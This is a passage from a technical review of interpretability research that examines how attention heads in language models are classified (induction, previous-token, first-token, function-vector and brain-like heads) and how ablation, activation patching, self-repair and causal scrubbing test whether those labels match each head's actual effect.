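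Measuring this coefficient throughout training gives a curve for each head. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues clustered these curves and report that the clusters coincide with the classes. In the second layer, four clustering algorithms all separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. The match is weaker in the first layer. With two clusters, multigram head 0.0 is grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads. With three, either head 0.0 or the current-token head splits off, depending on the algorithm. The researchers chose the number of clusters by eye because the standard measures of cluster quality didn't work well with only eight curves per layer, so the match is partly a result of that choice.

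Better evidence comes from three more models trained in the same way from different random starting weights. Clusters fitted to the first model mostly sorted the heads of the others correctly. The exceptions were a previous-token head that was grouped with the current-token heads in one model, and a current-token head that didn't stand out in another.

The coefficient also differed within a class. The two induction heads had nearly equal values on general text at the end of training, but head 1.6 had a much higher value on code. The repeated sequences that depend on that head more often contain punctuation and special characters. But the method needs copies of the model saved throughout training, and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues say they couldn't have clustered the heads confidently without seeing how the curves developed.

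Their labels describe the heads' roles at the end of training, after about 50,000 steps, and some heads had different roles earlier. At step 8,500, head 0.7 helped complete words such as "transformation" and did not yet handle brackets. Head 0.0 helped predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", a role that head 1.0 later took over.

### A category for heads that detect repetition

*The Anxiety of Influence* sorts heads in GPT-2 small into three categories that don't overlap: 3 membership-testing heads in layers 0 and 1, 11 previous-token heads in layers 2 to 6, and 16 induction heads in layers 5 to 11. The other 114 of the model's 144 heads have no category.

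The test for membership-testing heads uses 100 sets of three sentences. In one sentence a word such as "doctor" occurs twice, in another nothing repeats, and in the third a synonym such as "physician" takes the place of the second "doctor". A head qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- A repeated word gives its first occurrence more than 0.05 of its attention on average.
- This is more than three times what an unrepeated word gives to a random earlier position.
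- Fewer than 10% of repeated words give their first occurrence less than 0.01.

Four heads qualified, with ratios of 146 (head 0.1), 74 (head 0.5), 53 (head 1.11) and 51 (head 3.0). The next head had a ratio of 2.7, so any threshold between 2.7 and 51 would have selected the same four.

#### Why head 3.0 lost its label

A Bloom filter gives more false positives as it fills up, so the study tested whether the heads also give more as the text contains more distinct tokens. A false positive here is a new token that still gives the earlier text more than 0.1 of its attention in total. In the first version of the experiment, texts with more distinct tokens were also longer, and this extra length caused the increase in head 3.0's false positives that had seemed to follow the Bloom filter formula closely. The second version kept every text at 200 tokens by padding the unused positions.

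| Different tokens in the text | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0.1 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Head 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Head 1.11 | 62.7% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Head 3.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary heads | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Head 3.0 behaves like the ordinary heads in this test, so the study relabelled it a "prefix-attention head", one that attends to earlier text in general. The new label may go too far, because a match clearly changes where the head attends, even though it also attends to earlier text without one. In the original sentences, it gave 0.28 of its attention to the first occurrence of a repeated word, compared with 0.005 to a random earlier position when the word was new. This fits its older label of duplicate-token head from the IOI circuit.

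The evidence that head 1.11 is a Bloom filter is also weaker than it looks. With 50 or more different tokens, its false positive rate matches that of the ordinary heads. The study reports a perfect fit to the Bloom filter formula ($R^2=1.0$), but three of the five measurements are 100%. That leaves two informative points for two free parameters, so almost any curve that rises to 100% would fit. Heads 0.1 and 0.5 are much more convincing as detectors of repetition, although their false positive rates are far too low for a classical Bloom filter with 64 bits.

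The three-way division leaves out duplicate-token heads, the category that membership-testing heads resemble most. The study argues that membership-testing heads differ because they respond to repeated tokens of any kind, not just names. They average 0.70 on its index of how well a head's response carries over from names to other tokens, while heads that are only duplicate-token heads average 0.49. This is a difference of degree, and a taxonomy could reasonably treat both as one category.

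### Sorting heads by their attention on one task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) classifies all 1,088 heads of five Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In its copying task, the model receives five unrelated words, a target word and ten distractors, then the same five words again, and has to produce the target.

For each head, they measure attention from the last token, averaged over many such prompts. A head is a candidate for one of three labels if it gives more than 0.30 of its attention to the first token, more than 0.20 to the previous token, or more than 0.15 to the earlier copy of the current token. They divide each amount by its threshold, and the largest ratio decides the label if it is at least 1.5 times the next largest. Otherwise, they look at the entropy of the attention, which is high when a head spreads its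 attention over many tokens. A head with at least 3 bits of entropy is labeled *diffuse*. A head with less entropy gets the label with the largest ratio if it passes that label's threshold, and is also labeled diffuse if it doesn't.

Suppose a head gives 0.36 of its attention to the first token, 0.21 to the previous token and 0.03 to the earlier copy. Dividing these weights by their thresholds gives 1.2, 1.05 and 0.2, so none dominates. If the remaining 0.40 is spread evenly over the other 19 tokens, the entropy is 3.4 bits and the head is diffuse. If all of it falls on the target word, the entropy is 1.7 bits and the head counts as a first-token head, even though it gives the most attention to the token an induction head should attend to.

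This can happen because the rule has no entry for the target word. The scheme applies the label "induction" to heads that attend to the earlier copy of the current token, which most other studies would call duplicate-token heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge this and measure attention to the target separately. Their percentages imply that 27 heads carry the induction label, while 100 heads show the standard induction pattern.

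| Share of heads (%) | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 35.4 | 56.9 | 62.8 | 56.2 | 67.2 |
| Diffuse | 35.4 | 25.7 | 28.9 | 32.0 | 26.6 |
| Previous token | 22.9 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| "Induction" | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

First-token heads are the largest class in every model except the smallest, where they tie with diffuse heads. The text of the study gives their share as 35% to 63%, but its table goes up to 67%. These figures come from one position in one artificial task, and a head that attends to the first token there may do something else on ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, 11 heads (8.6%) are previous-token heads, which is between the 13 and 8 that *Spectral Probe-Circuits* found with its two thresholds.

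When the researchers repeated the classification on new samples of words, 77% to 87% of the labels stayed the same. Much of this agreement would arise by chance, because most heads belong to one or two classes. In Pythia-1.4B, two random labellings with the proportions in the table would agree on 52% of heads. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7% to 35% of the labels, so the thresholds can matter more than the sample.

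### Sorting heads by their weights alone

One can also sort heads without running the model, using only the singular values of their QK matrices. One researcher tried this on dense models from the Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 families, the largest with 405 billion parameters. The method squares each head's singular values, divides them by their mean, and makes a 24-bin histogram. K-means clustering then sorts the histograms into six groups. Each group's average histogram closely follows a gamma distribution, which has a shape parameter $\alpha$ and a scale parameter $\theta$.

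The mean of a gamma distribution is $\alpha\theta$. Dividing the singular values by their mean sets this to 1, so $\theta$ should be close to $1/\alpha$. The groups therefore differ mainly in one number, which reflects how unequal the singular values are. The researcher chose the numbers of bins and groups because they made the plots clear, and there is no known reason for the gamma shape.

Nobody has shown that these groups match known roles. The groups are only numbered, and comparing them with what the heads do has been proposed but not done. Singular values also limit how good the match could be, because they don't show which directions a head compares. As with copying and suppression, the matrices $I$ and $-I$ have the same singular values, but as a QK matrix $I$ would make a head attend to earlier copies of the current token, while $-I$ would make it avoid them. These model families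 also use rotary position embedding, so the plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$ leaves out the effect of distance, which a previous-token head depends on.

A second version of the method sorts layers instead of heads. It averages over the heads of each layer and uses the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of the squared singular values. In Llama 3.1 405B, for example, layers 33 to 48 have unusually low kurtosis, which could mean that they serve many purposes or that they are not fully trained.

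### Sorting heads by subject in an image model

In models that combine images and text, researchers can sort heads by the subject of their output. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *DeAR* for the last four layers of a CLIP image encoder. They first use an existing method to list the phrases that best describe each head's output. A language model turns the phrases into vectors, and a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance finds 12 groups, including animals, emotions and photographic styles. From these they pick five that matter for recognizing images in general: color, shape, texture, object and location.

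They then assign each of a head's $N$ phrases to the nearest cluster. If $P(c_j)$ is the share of phrases in cluster $c_j$, the head's concept entropy is

$$H=-\sum_j P(c_j)\log_2 P(c_j).$$

A head has an entropy of 0 if all its phrases concern color, 1 bit if half concern color and half concern texture, and 2.32 bits if they are split equally among five clusters. Heads with low entropy are *attribute heads*, those with high entropy are *generalization heads*, and those in between are *mixed heads*. For instance, one head in the last layer has phrases about green tones and charcoal gray, and another has phrases about photographs taken in Barcelona, Tokyo and Texas.

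Low entropy is good evidence that a head specializes in a subject, at least if the phrases describe the head well. High entropy is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the head handles many concepts or that no phrase describes its output well. The method lists phrases for every head, and poorly matching phrases could come from any cluster. Calling such a head a "generalization head" assumes that it handles many concepts.

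### One pattern, many names

Each study defines its own categories, so the same behavior can have several names. The clearest example is attention to the first token, or to special tokens in general.

| Name | Study | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| vertical | Kovaleva and colleagues | an image classifier sees bright columns |
| delimiter head | Pande and colleagues | special tokens get over three times the attention that they would get if it were uniform |
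| attention sink | Gu and colleagues | the first token gets over 0.3 of the attention, averaged over all positions |
| BOS sink | Bayat Makou and colleagues | the first token gets over 0.30 of the last token's attention, and no other pattern comes close |
| BOS specialist | *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* | the first token gets over 0.10 of the attention from certain boundary tokens |

"BOS" stands for "beginning of sequence", the marker at the start of a text. A head that gives the first token 0.2 of its attention at every position would be a BOS specialist but neither an attention sink nor a BOS sink. The term "induction head" has the reverse problem, since it covers two different patterns. It is therefore safe to compare the number of heads of a given type in two models only if the same code produced both counts.

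### What the categories are used for

Ma and colleagues sort heads to protect some of them. To adapt CLIP to a new task, they freeze its weights and add trainable tokens for color, shape, texture, object and location. In the generalization heads, they set the attention scores between these tokens and the original ones to minus infinity, so that the new information can't affect what those heads compute. They do the same in heads that specialise in something else, such as numbers or text. The method did better than earlier ones across fifteen datasets. Showing that the categories caused the improvement would require a comparison with a mask that protects the same number of randomly chosen heads.

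Bayat Makou and colleagues use their labels to examine how circuits differ, where a circuit is a small set of connections between heads and MLPs that is enough to perform a task. They extracted 75 circuits for the copying task, using words of different frequency, and found that circuits for rare and common words contained somewhat different connections. However, adding the connections found for only one frequency range to those shared by all the circuits raised accuracy on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on that range. The labels help explain this result, since the connections between previous-token and induction heads were nearly always shared, while those found for only one range disproportionately involved first-token and diffuse heads. A category of "rare-word heads" based on which circuits the heads appear in would therefore have had little to do with what they compute.

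The most practical use is reducing the compute and memory that models need for long texts. Ordinary attention compares every new token with all the earlier ones, so the total compute grows with the square of the text's length, and the model has to store keys and values for the whole text. If only some heads retrieve details from far back, the others don't need access to the whole text. DuoAttention, a method from 2024, keeps full attention for retrieval heads and gives the others a sparse form that covers only part of the text.

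Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, go further. They keep full attention only in selected heads and give the rest linear attention, which replaces the stored keys and values with a running summary of fixed size. They select heads by their effect on the answer instead of their attention patterns. In a long-text retrieval task, they replace a head's output with its output on a slightly altered prompt that has a different answer, and measure how far the preference for the right answer falls. This takes only a few runs of the model. In any one layer, a few heads contributed a lot and many contributed almost nothing, so selecting whole layers would have kept full attention in heads that don't need it.

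Tan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B, retraining the model after the change. With seven linear heads for every full-attention head, the model handled long texts as well as one that used full attention in one layer out of four. Choosing heads instead of layers therefore let them use half as much full attention. They also report that the method did more than 10% better than layer-based designs on hard reasoning tasks.

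The new model improved on the original Qwen3-1.7B by over 69% on needle-in-a-haystack tests with 512,000 tokens of context. But it had also received 15 billion tokens of further training, including training on long texts, which the original had not. The comparison with layer-based designs is more informative about the categories because all of those models had the same training.

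## Testing whether a head's label matches its effect on the model

Attention patterns and weights show what a head could contribute. Researchers test its actual effect by changing the head while the model runs and measuring how the output changes. The result depends on how they change the head and how the rest of the model responds.

### How much information an attention weight moves

A label can go wrong before anyone intervenes, because a large attention weight doesn't necessarily move much information, as the short value vectors of attention sinks show. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output as

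$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=W_O(W_V x+b_V),$$

and measure the contribution of token $j$ by the length of its whole term, $A_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a separator whose $f(x)$ has length 0.5, and 0.2 to a noun whose $f(x)$ has length 4. The contributions then have lengths 0.4 and 0.8. The noun contributes twice as much as the separator with a quarter of the attention.

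In BERT these lengths vary considerably, from 0.96 to 12.66 in one head of the second layer. The separator's vectors tend to be shorter where it receives more attention (a rank correlation of −0.69), while ordinary words show almost no such trend (−0.06). Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the separator contributes little despite the attention it receives, which supports Clark and colleagues' guess that a head attends to the separator when the head's function doesn't apply. Common words also have shorter vectors than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and rarity), but attention weight is almost unrelated to rarity (0.06). A word like "the" can therefore contribute little to a head's output even when the head attends to it.

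The correction measures how much a token adds to the head's output, but the addition may still be useless. Two long vectors pointing in opposite directions can cancel out. The bias term $W_O b_V$ also affects the length of every token's vector, although the head adds the same bias wherever it attends.

### Zero ablation, mean ablation and activation patching

To test whether a head's output matters, researchers must replace it. *Zero ablation* replaces the output with zeros, and *mean ablation* replaces it with the head's average output over many texts. *Activation patching* replaces it with the head's output on another prompt, usually one that differs only in the detail being studied. Researchers call this *resample ablation* when the other prompt is chosen at random.

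These methods can give different results for the same head. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the right answer on some prompt, 1.5 on average over all texts, and −1 on an altered prompt with a different answer. If the rest of the model doesn't change in response, zero ablation lowers the logit by 2, mean ablation by 0.5, and patching from the altered prompt by 3. Mean ablation excludes whatever the head contributes to every text, and patching isolates what depends on the altered detail.

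*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that zero is also not a neutral value. Suppose part of a model has an activation of 4 for true statements and 2 for false ones, so the neutral value is 3. Setting the activation to 0 gives later layers a stronger "false" signal than any false statement would, so an experiment meant to remove a signal inserts a strong wrong one instead.

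### Why other parts of the model can hide the effect

When Wang and colleagues disabled the three name movers in the IOI circuit, other heads took over, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly disables units during training, so it might teach a model to cope with missing parts.

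Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. They first calculated a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through later layers. They then resample-ablated the head and measured how far the logit fell. If the direct effect was 0.5 and the logit fell by only 0.2, self-repair compensated for the other 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but its size varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

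Some of this compensation comes from layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual-stream vector, and the final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If $\ell$ is the original logit, $d$ the head's direct effect, and $S$ and $S'$ the divisors before and after removal, the logit changes by

$$\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\ell-\frac{S}{S'}\,d .$$

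With $\ell=10$ and $d=0.5$, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5 if the divisor ratio is 1.02, and rises by 0.07 if the ratio is 1.06. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that normalisation makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed, because zero ablation can distort the vector's length most.

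Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's effect. If a head's direct effect is to add 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does, and that it is this kind of opposition, which is present before anyone removes anything. They asked four models whether statements were true, and gradually changed the activation of the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict. Let $\lambda$ be 1 at the normal value and −1 at the value for the opposite statement. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict then follows a nearly straight line,

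$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda .$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component opposes the verdict more as the signal gets stronger and less as it weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well, whereas a component that switched on only when the signal disappeared would have produced a bend.

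They also tested the IOI circuit, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the line, all with negative slopes. If this is right, "backup head" is a misleading label for these heads, since they were already active before the name movers were disabled. But most of the evidence comes from one word of output in one task, and from components chosen because they had readable word lists. This evidence doesn't rule out other causes of self-repair elsewhere.

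Compensation makes a small ablation effect hard to interpret, because the head may be unimportant or the rest of the model may have made up for its loss. A large effect is more informative. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. If this holds, induction heads are a good case for testing labels by ablation.

### Removing induction heads

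*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, by Crosbie and Shutova, tests whether models need induction heads for few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt. Crosbie and Shutova ranked all the heads in Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads) by prefix-matching score, then mean-ablated the top 1% and the top 3%. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers.

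In one group of tasks, the model labels a sequence of letters "Foo" if it follows a pattern, such as repetition (Q A Q A), and "Bar" if it doesn't. In another, it labels pairs of words by category, for example "Foo" for a fruit and an animal and "Bar" for a piece of furniture and a profession. The table gives accuracy in percent. Tasks with two labels include ten solved examples, and tasks with four labels include twenty.

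| Model and task | Full model | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
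| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Disabling just ten of Llama's 1,024 heads lowers its accuracy most of the way from 91% to the 50% expected from guessing. These heads also matter for tasks that literal copying can't solve. In the two-label word task, no example shares a word pair with the question, and if the question is about "mango shark", the prompt never contains "mango monkey".

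On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improve accuracy over none. For judging whether a sentence is subjective, removing the top 1% of heads in Llama reduced this improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. For judging sentiment, the reduction was 113%, so the examples now lowered accuracy. But for detecting hate speech, removing the top 1% of heads in Llama had no more effect than removing random heads.

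These experiments show that the heads matter, but not necessarily because of their induction patterns. To test this, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that the label describes, from each token to those that had followed similar tokens. In Llama, blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy on repetition to 65.3%, nearly as much as ablating the heads. In InternLM2, blocking it in the top 3% lowered accuracy to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% when the heads were ablated. This may be because a blocked head has to attend to other tokens and then writes misleading information, while an ablated head writes only its average output.

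The blocking test is less specific than it sounds. In the letter tasks, the blocked tokens were the labels, line breaks and colons, so the test would impair any head that reads the labels of earlier examples, whether or not the head finds them by matching what came before.

### Function-vector heads

Function-vector heads also read the examples in a prompt. If a prompt contains several words with their opposites, these heads write a vector, called a function vector, that represents the task "give the opposite". Adding this vector to the residual stream on a different prompt makes the model do the task even if that prompt has no useful examples.

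Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, find them by activation patching. They average a head's output over normal prompts for a task $t$ to get $\bar a^t$. They then take a prompt $\tilde p$ in which the example answers are shuffled, replace the head's output with $\bar a^t$, and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ increases:

$$S_{FV}=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a^t)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y].$$

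A high-scoring head can supply task information that the shuffled examples no longer provide. Summing the average outputs of the top 2% of heads and inserting the result into the residual stream restored most of the lost accuracy in nearly all the models tested.

Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both function-vector score and induction score. In the other five, only 5% to 15% of the top induction heads were also top function-vector heads. But the two scores are related. In most models, the top heads of each type ranked above 90% to 95% of all heads on the other score.

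Mean-ablating the top function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than mean-ablating the top induction heads, especially in the larger models, although removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random ones. A second experiment excluded from ablation any head in the top 2% for the other score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally.

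#### How the two results fit together

Both studies found that removing the heads with the highest induction scores harms few-shot learning more than removing random heads does, but they disagree about why. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the harm to a minority of induction heads that also carry function vectors. Crosbie and Shutova didn't measure function-vector scores, so some of the ten or so heads most important to Llama's performance could also carry function vectors.

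The tasks also differ. "Foo" and "Bar" have no meaning apart from the examples, so the model has to find the right label in the prompt and repeat it, which suits an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt took most of their tasks from a suite that includes capitalising words and naming the next item in a series, where the answer needn't appear in the prompt. Induction heads could matter much more for the first kind of task than for the second.

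The comparison also favours function-vector heads. Their score measures how much a head improves answers in few-shot tasks, so removing them is expected to reduce few-shot accuracy. The induction score measures only where a head attends in repeated random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads on one set of tasks and tested them on another, which prevents a head from qualifying through a single task, but still only the function-vector label is based on a head's effect. The result shows that an attention score predicts importance less well than a causal score does, but not that matching and copying are unimportant to the model.

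Some of the disagreement with older work comes from different definitions of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on this measure in models with over 345 million parameters. However, Olsson and colleagues found that removing most other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. For example, if the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the difference is 0.4. If removing a head raises the losses to 3.3 and 2.8, the difference grows to 0.5 even though the model predicts both tokens worse.

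Labels may also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction helps heads develop the function-vector role, and that these heads gradually stopped doing induction. They also consider whether the heads kept doing induction while taking on other functions, which would lower their induction scores by spreading their attention. They find this less likely because function-vector heads with low induction scores also have a large effect on the model.

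#### More induction without better learning

Strengthening a model's induction heads does not necessarily improve its few-shot learning, which suggests that induction scores are not a reliable measure of importance. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, with and without short artificial passages mixed in. Each passage consisted of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again, and models of the same size received the same amount of computation. The passages reliably increased induction activity, but scores on standard few-shot benchmarks hardly changed. On simpler tasks such as capitalising words, the best 1-billion-parameter model was the one trained on ordinary text alone.

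Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer (presumably one head, since no layer has more than 24) did more damage than removing random heads. The relative drop was largest in the models trained only on ordinary text, while the models with the most visible induction depended least on their top induction heads. Sabry and Belz conclude that the artificial passages spread induction over more heads, each of which the model could do without.

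### How complete is the standard description?

A head's label can be correct even if the usual account of how the head works is incomplete. Researchers tested the account of induction heads with *causal scrubbing*, which involves stating exactly which information a head is supposed to use, then replacing all its other inputs with those from an unrelated text. If the account is right, the model should predict just as well as before.

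One experiment used a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, in which heads 1.5 and 1.6 are induction heads, and measured the loss after tokens where induction tends to help. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when both heads received only unrelated text, so the effect to explain is the difference of 0.053. According to the standard account, an induction head's queries and values come directly from the token embeddings, and its keys come from the previous-token head. Keeping only this information recovered just 35% of the effect.

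Restricting one input at a time showed where the account fell short. With only the values restricted, the model recovered 90% of the effect, compared with 79% for the keys and 51% for the queries. The researchers then added what seemed to be missing:

| Information the induction heads may use | Effect recovered |
|---|---|
| the standard account | 35% |
| also the first-layer heads' average attention to the current token (and, for keys, to the previous one) | 62% |
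| also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 76% |
| also treating three first-layer heads as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

The last three tokens help because two matching tokens in a row are better evidence of repetition than one. The last step is needed because three first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token. Their attention patterns vary from text to text, but their output hardly varies, because attending to another copy of the same token has almost the same result as attending to the token itself. Looking only at the patterns would suggest that these heads were doing something more complicated.

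Heads 1.5 and 1.6 perform induction, so the label is right. But the simple circuit, in which one previous-token head feeds one induction head, accounts for about a third of the heads' effect, even in a model this small.

### Heads that resemble brain activity

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, by Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, gives the clearest case of a recognisable pattern with little effect on the model. People and language models completed eight kinds of sequence, such as AAABAAA, where the next element is B. The researchers recorded people's brain activity with scalp electrodes and looked for heads whose outputs differed between the kinds of sequence in a similar way to the brain activity.

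The study's two templates come from the 20 most brain-like heads in Llama-3.1-70B, of which nine were novelty heads, seven were repetition heads and four resembled both. Pinier and colleagues ranked the heads of 17 models by their match to each template and by three other scores. They then zero-ablated more and more heads from the top of each ranking and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads.

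| Heads ranked by | Largest extra loss compared with random heads (percentage points) | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| function-vector score | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| representing the abstract pattern in any format | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| similarity to brain activity | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| repetition template | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| novelty template | at most 0.3 | – |

Unlike the novelty template, the repetition template picks out heads that matter, though much less effectively than the function-vector score does. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads usually lowered it below 50%. Removing novelty heads also did less damage than removing random ones on seven of eight other tasks, and about the same on the eighth.

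This is less surprising given how common novelty heads are. By the study's threshold, 46.7% of all heads match the template, so the label describes something close to a default way of attending. Ablating random heads probably does more damage because they include more of the few heads that the task depends on. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that zero ablation can understate the importance of heads that do the same job as others. Their random heads also weren't matched to the novelty heads by layer.

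Function-vector heads often attend to the same unrepeated element as novelty heads, and in five of the eight kinds of sequence that element is also the right answer. Two heads can therefore attend to the answer equally often even though the model may depend heavily on one and hardly at all on the other.

A drop in accuracy after removing heads may not show what those heads do. Removing 130 repetition heads from Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, but a classifier could still identify the abstract pattern from the outputs of later heads every time. This suggests that the later heads don't need the repetition heads to supply a representation of the pattern, even though repetition heads tend to resemble the heads that represent it.

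### Testing labels that come from the weights

In all these experiments, researchers chose heads by their attention, their outputs or their effects. None also labeled the same heads from their weights and checked which label better predicts the damage. A simple comparison would be to rank a model's heads for copying by their prefix-matching scores and again by their OV matrices, then remove the top heads from each list and measure the loss on the same task. Elhelo and Geva came close when they removed heads chosen by weight-based relation scores, but they compared them only with random heads.

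*Every Ablation Is a Dose* tests weight-based labels on their own. Ahmad and colleagues searched the weights of their four models for neurons and singular components that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, as one would to find the parts that compute whether a statement is true. Most of the components they list are MLP neurons, but five of the 15 listed for Llama-3-8B belong to attention heads. Two of those five are singular components of head 22.1, one of which suppresses "true" and the other "correct" and "legitimate".

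The word lists were a poor guide to which components supported the verdict. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect. Many of the rest had no measurable effect or pushed towards the wrong answer, although their lists looked just as relevant. The weights alone did not identify the important neurons either. The researchers first noticed these neurons in the model's activations, then found them again among many others when they searched the weights.

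The weights were more useful for predicting interactions. For each later component, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely its read direction matched the write direction of the important neurons, much as a composition score does for heads. In all four models, this match predicted the size of the slope $\gamma_r$ reasonably well, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. It couldn't predict the sign, so a researcher could estimate from the weights how strongly two components interact but would have to intervene to learn whether the later one reinforces or opposes the signal.
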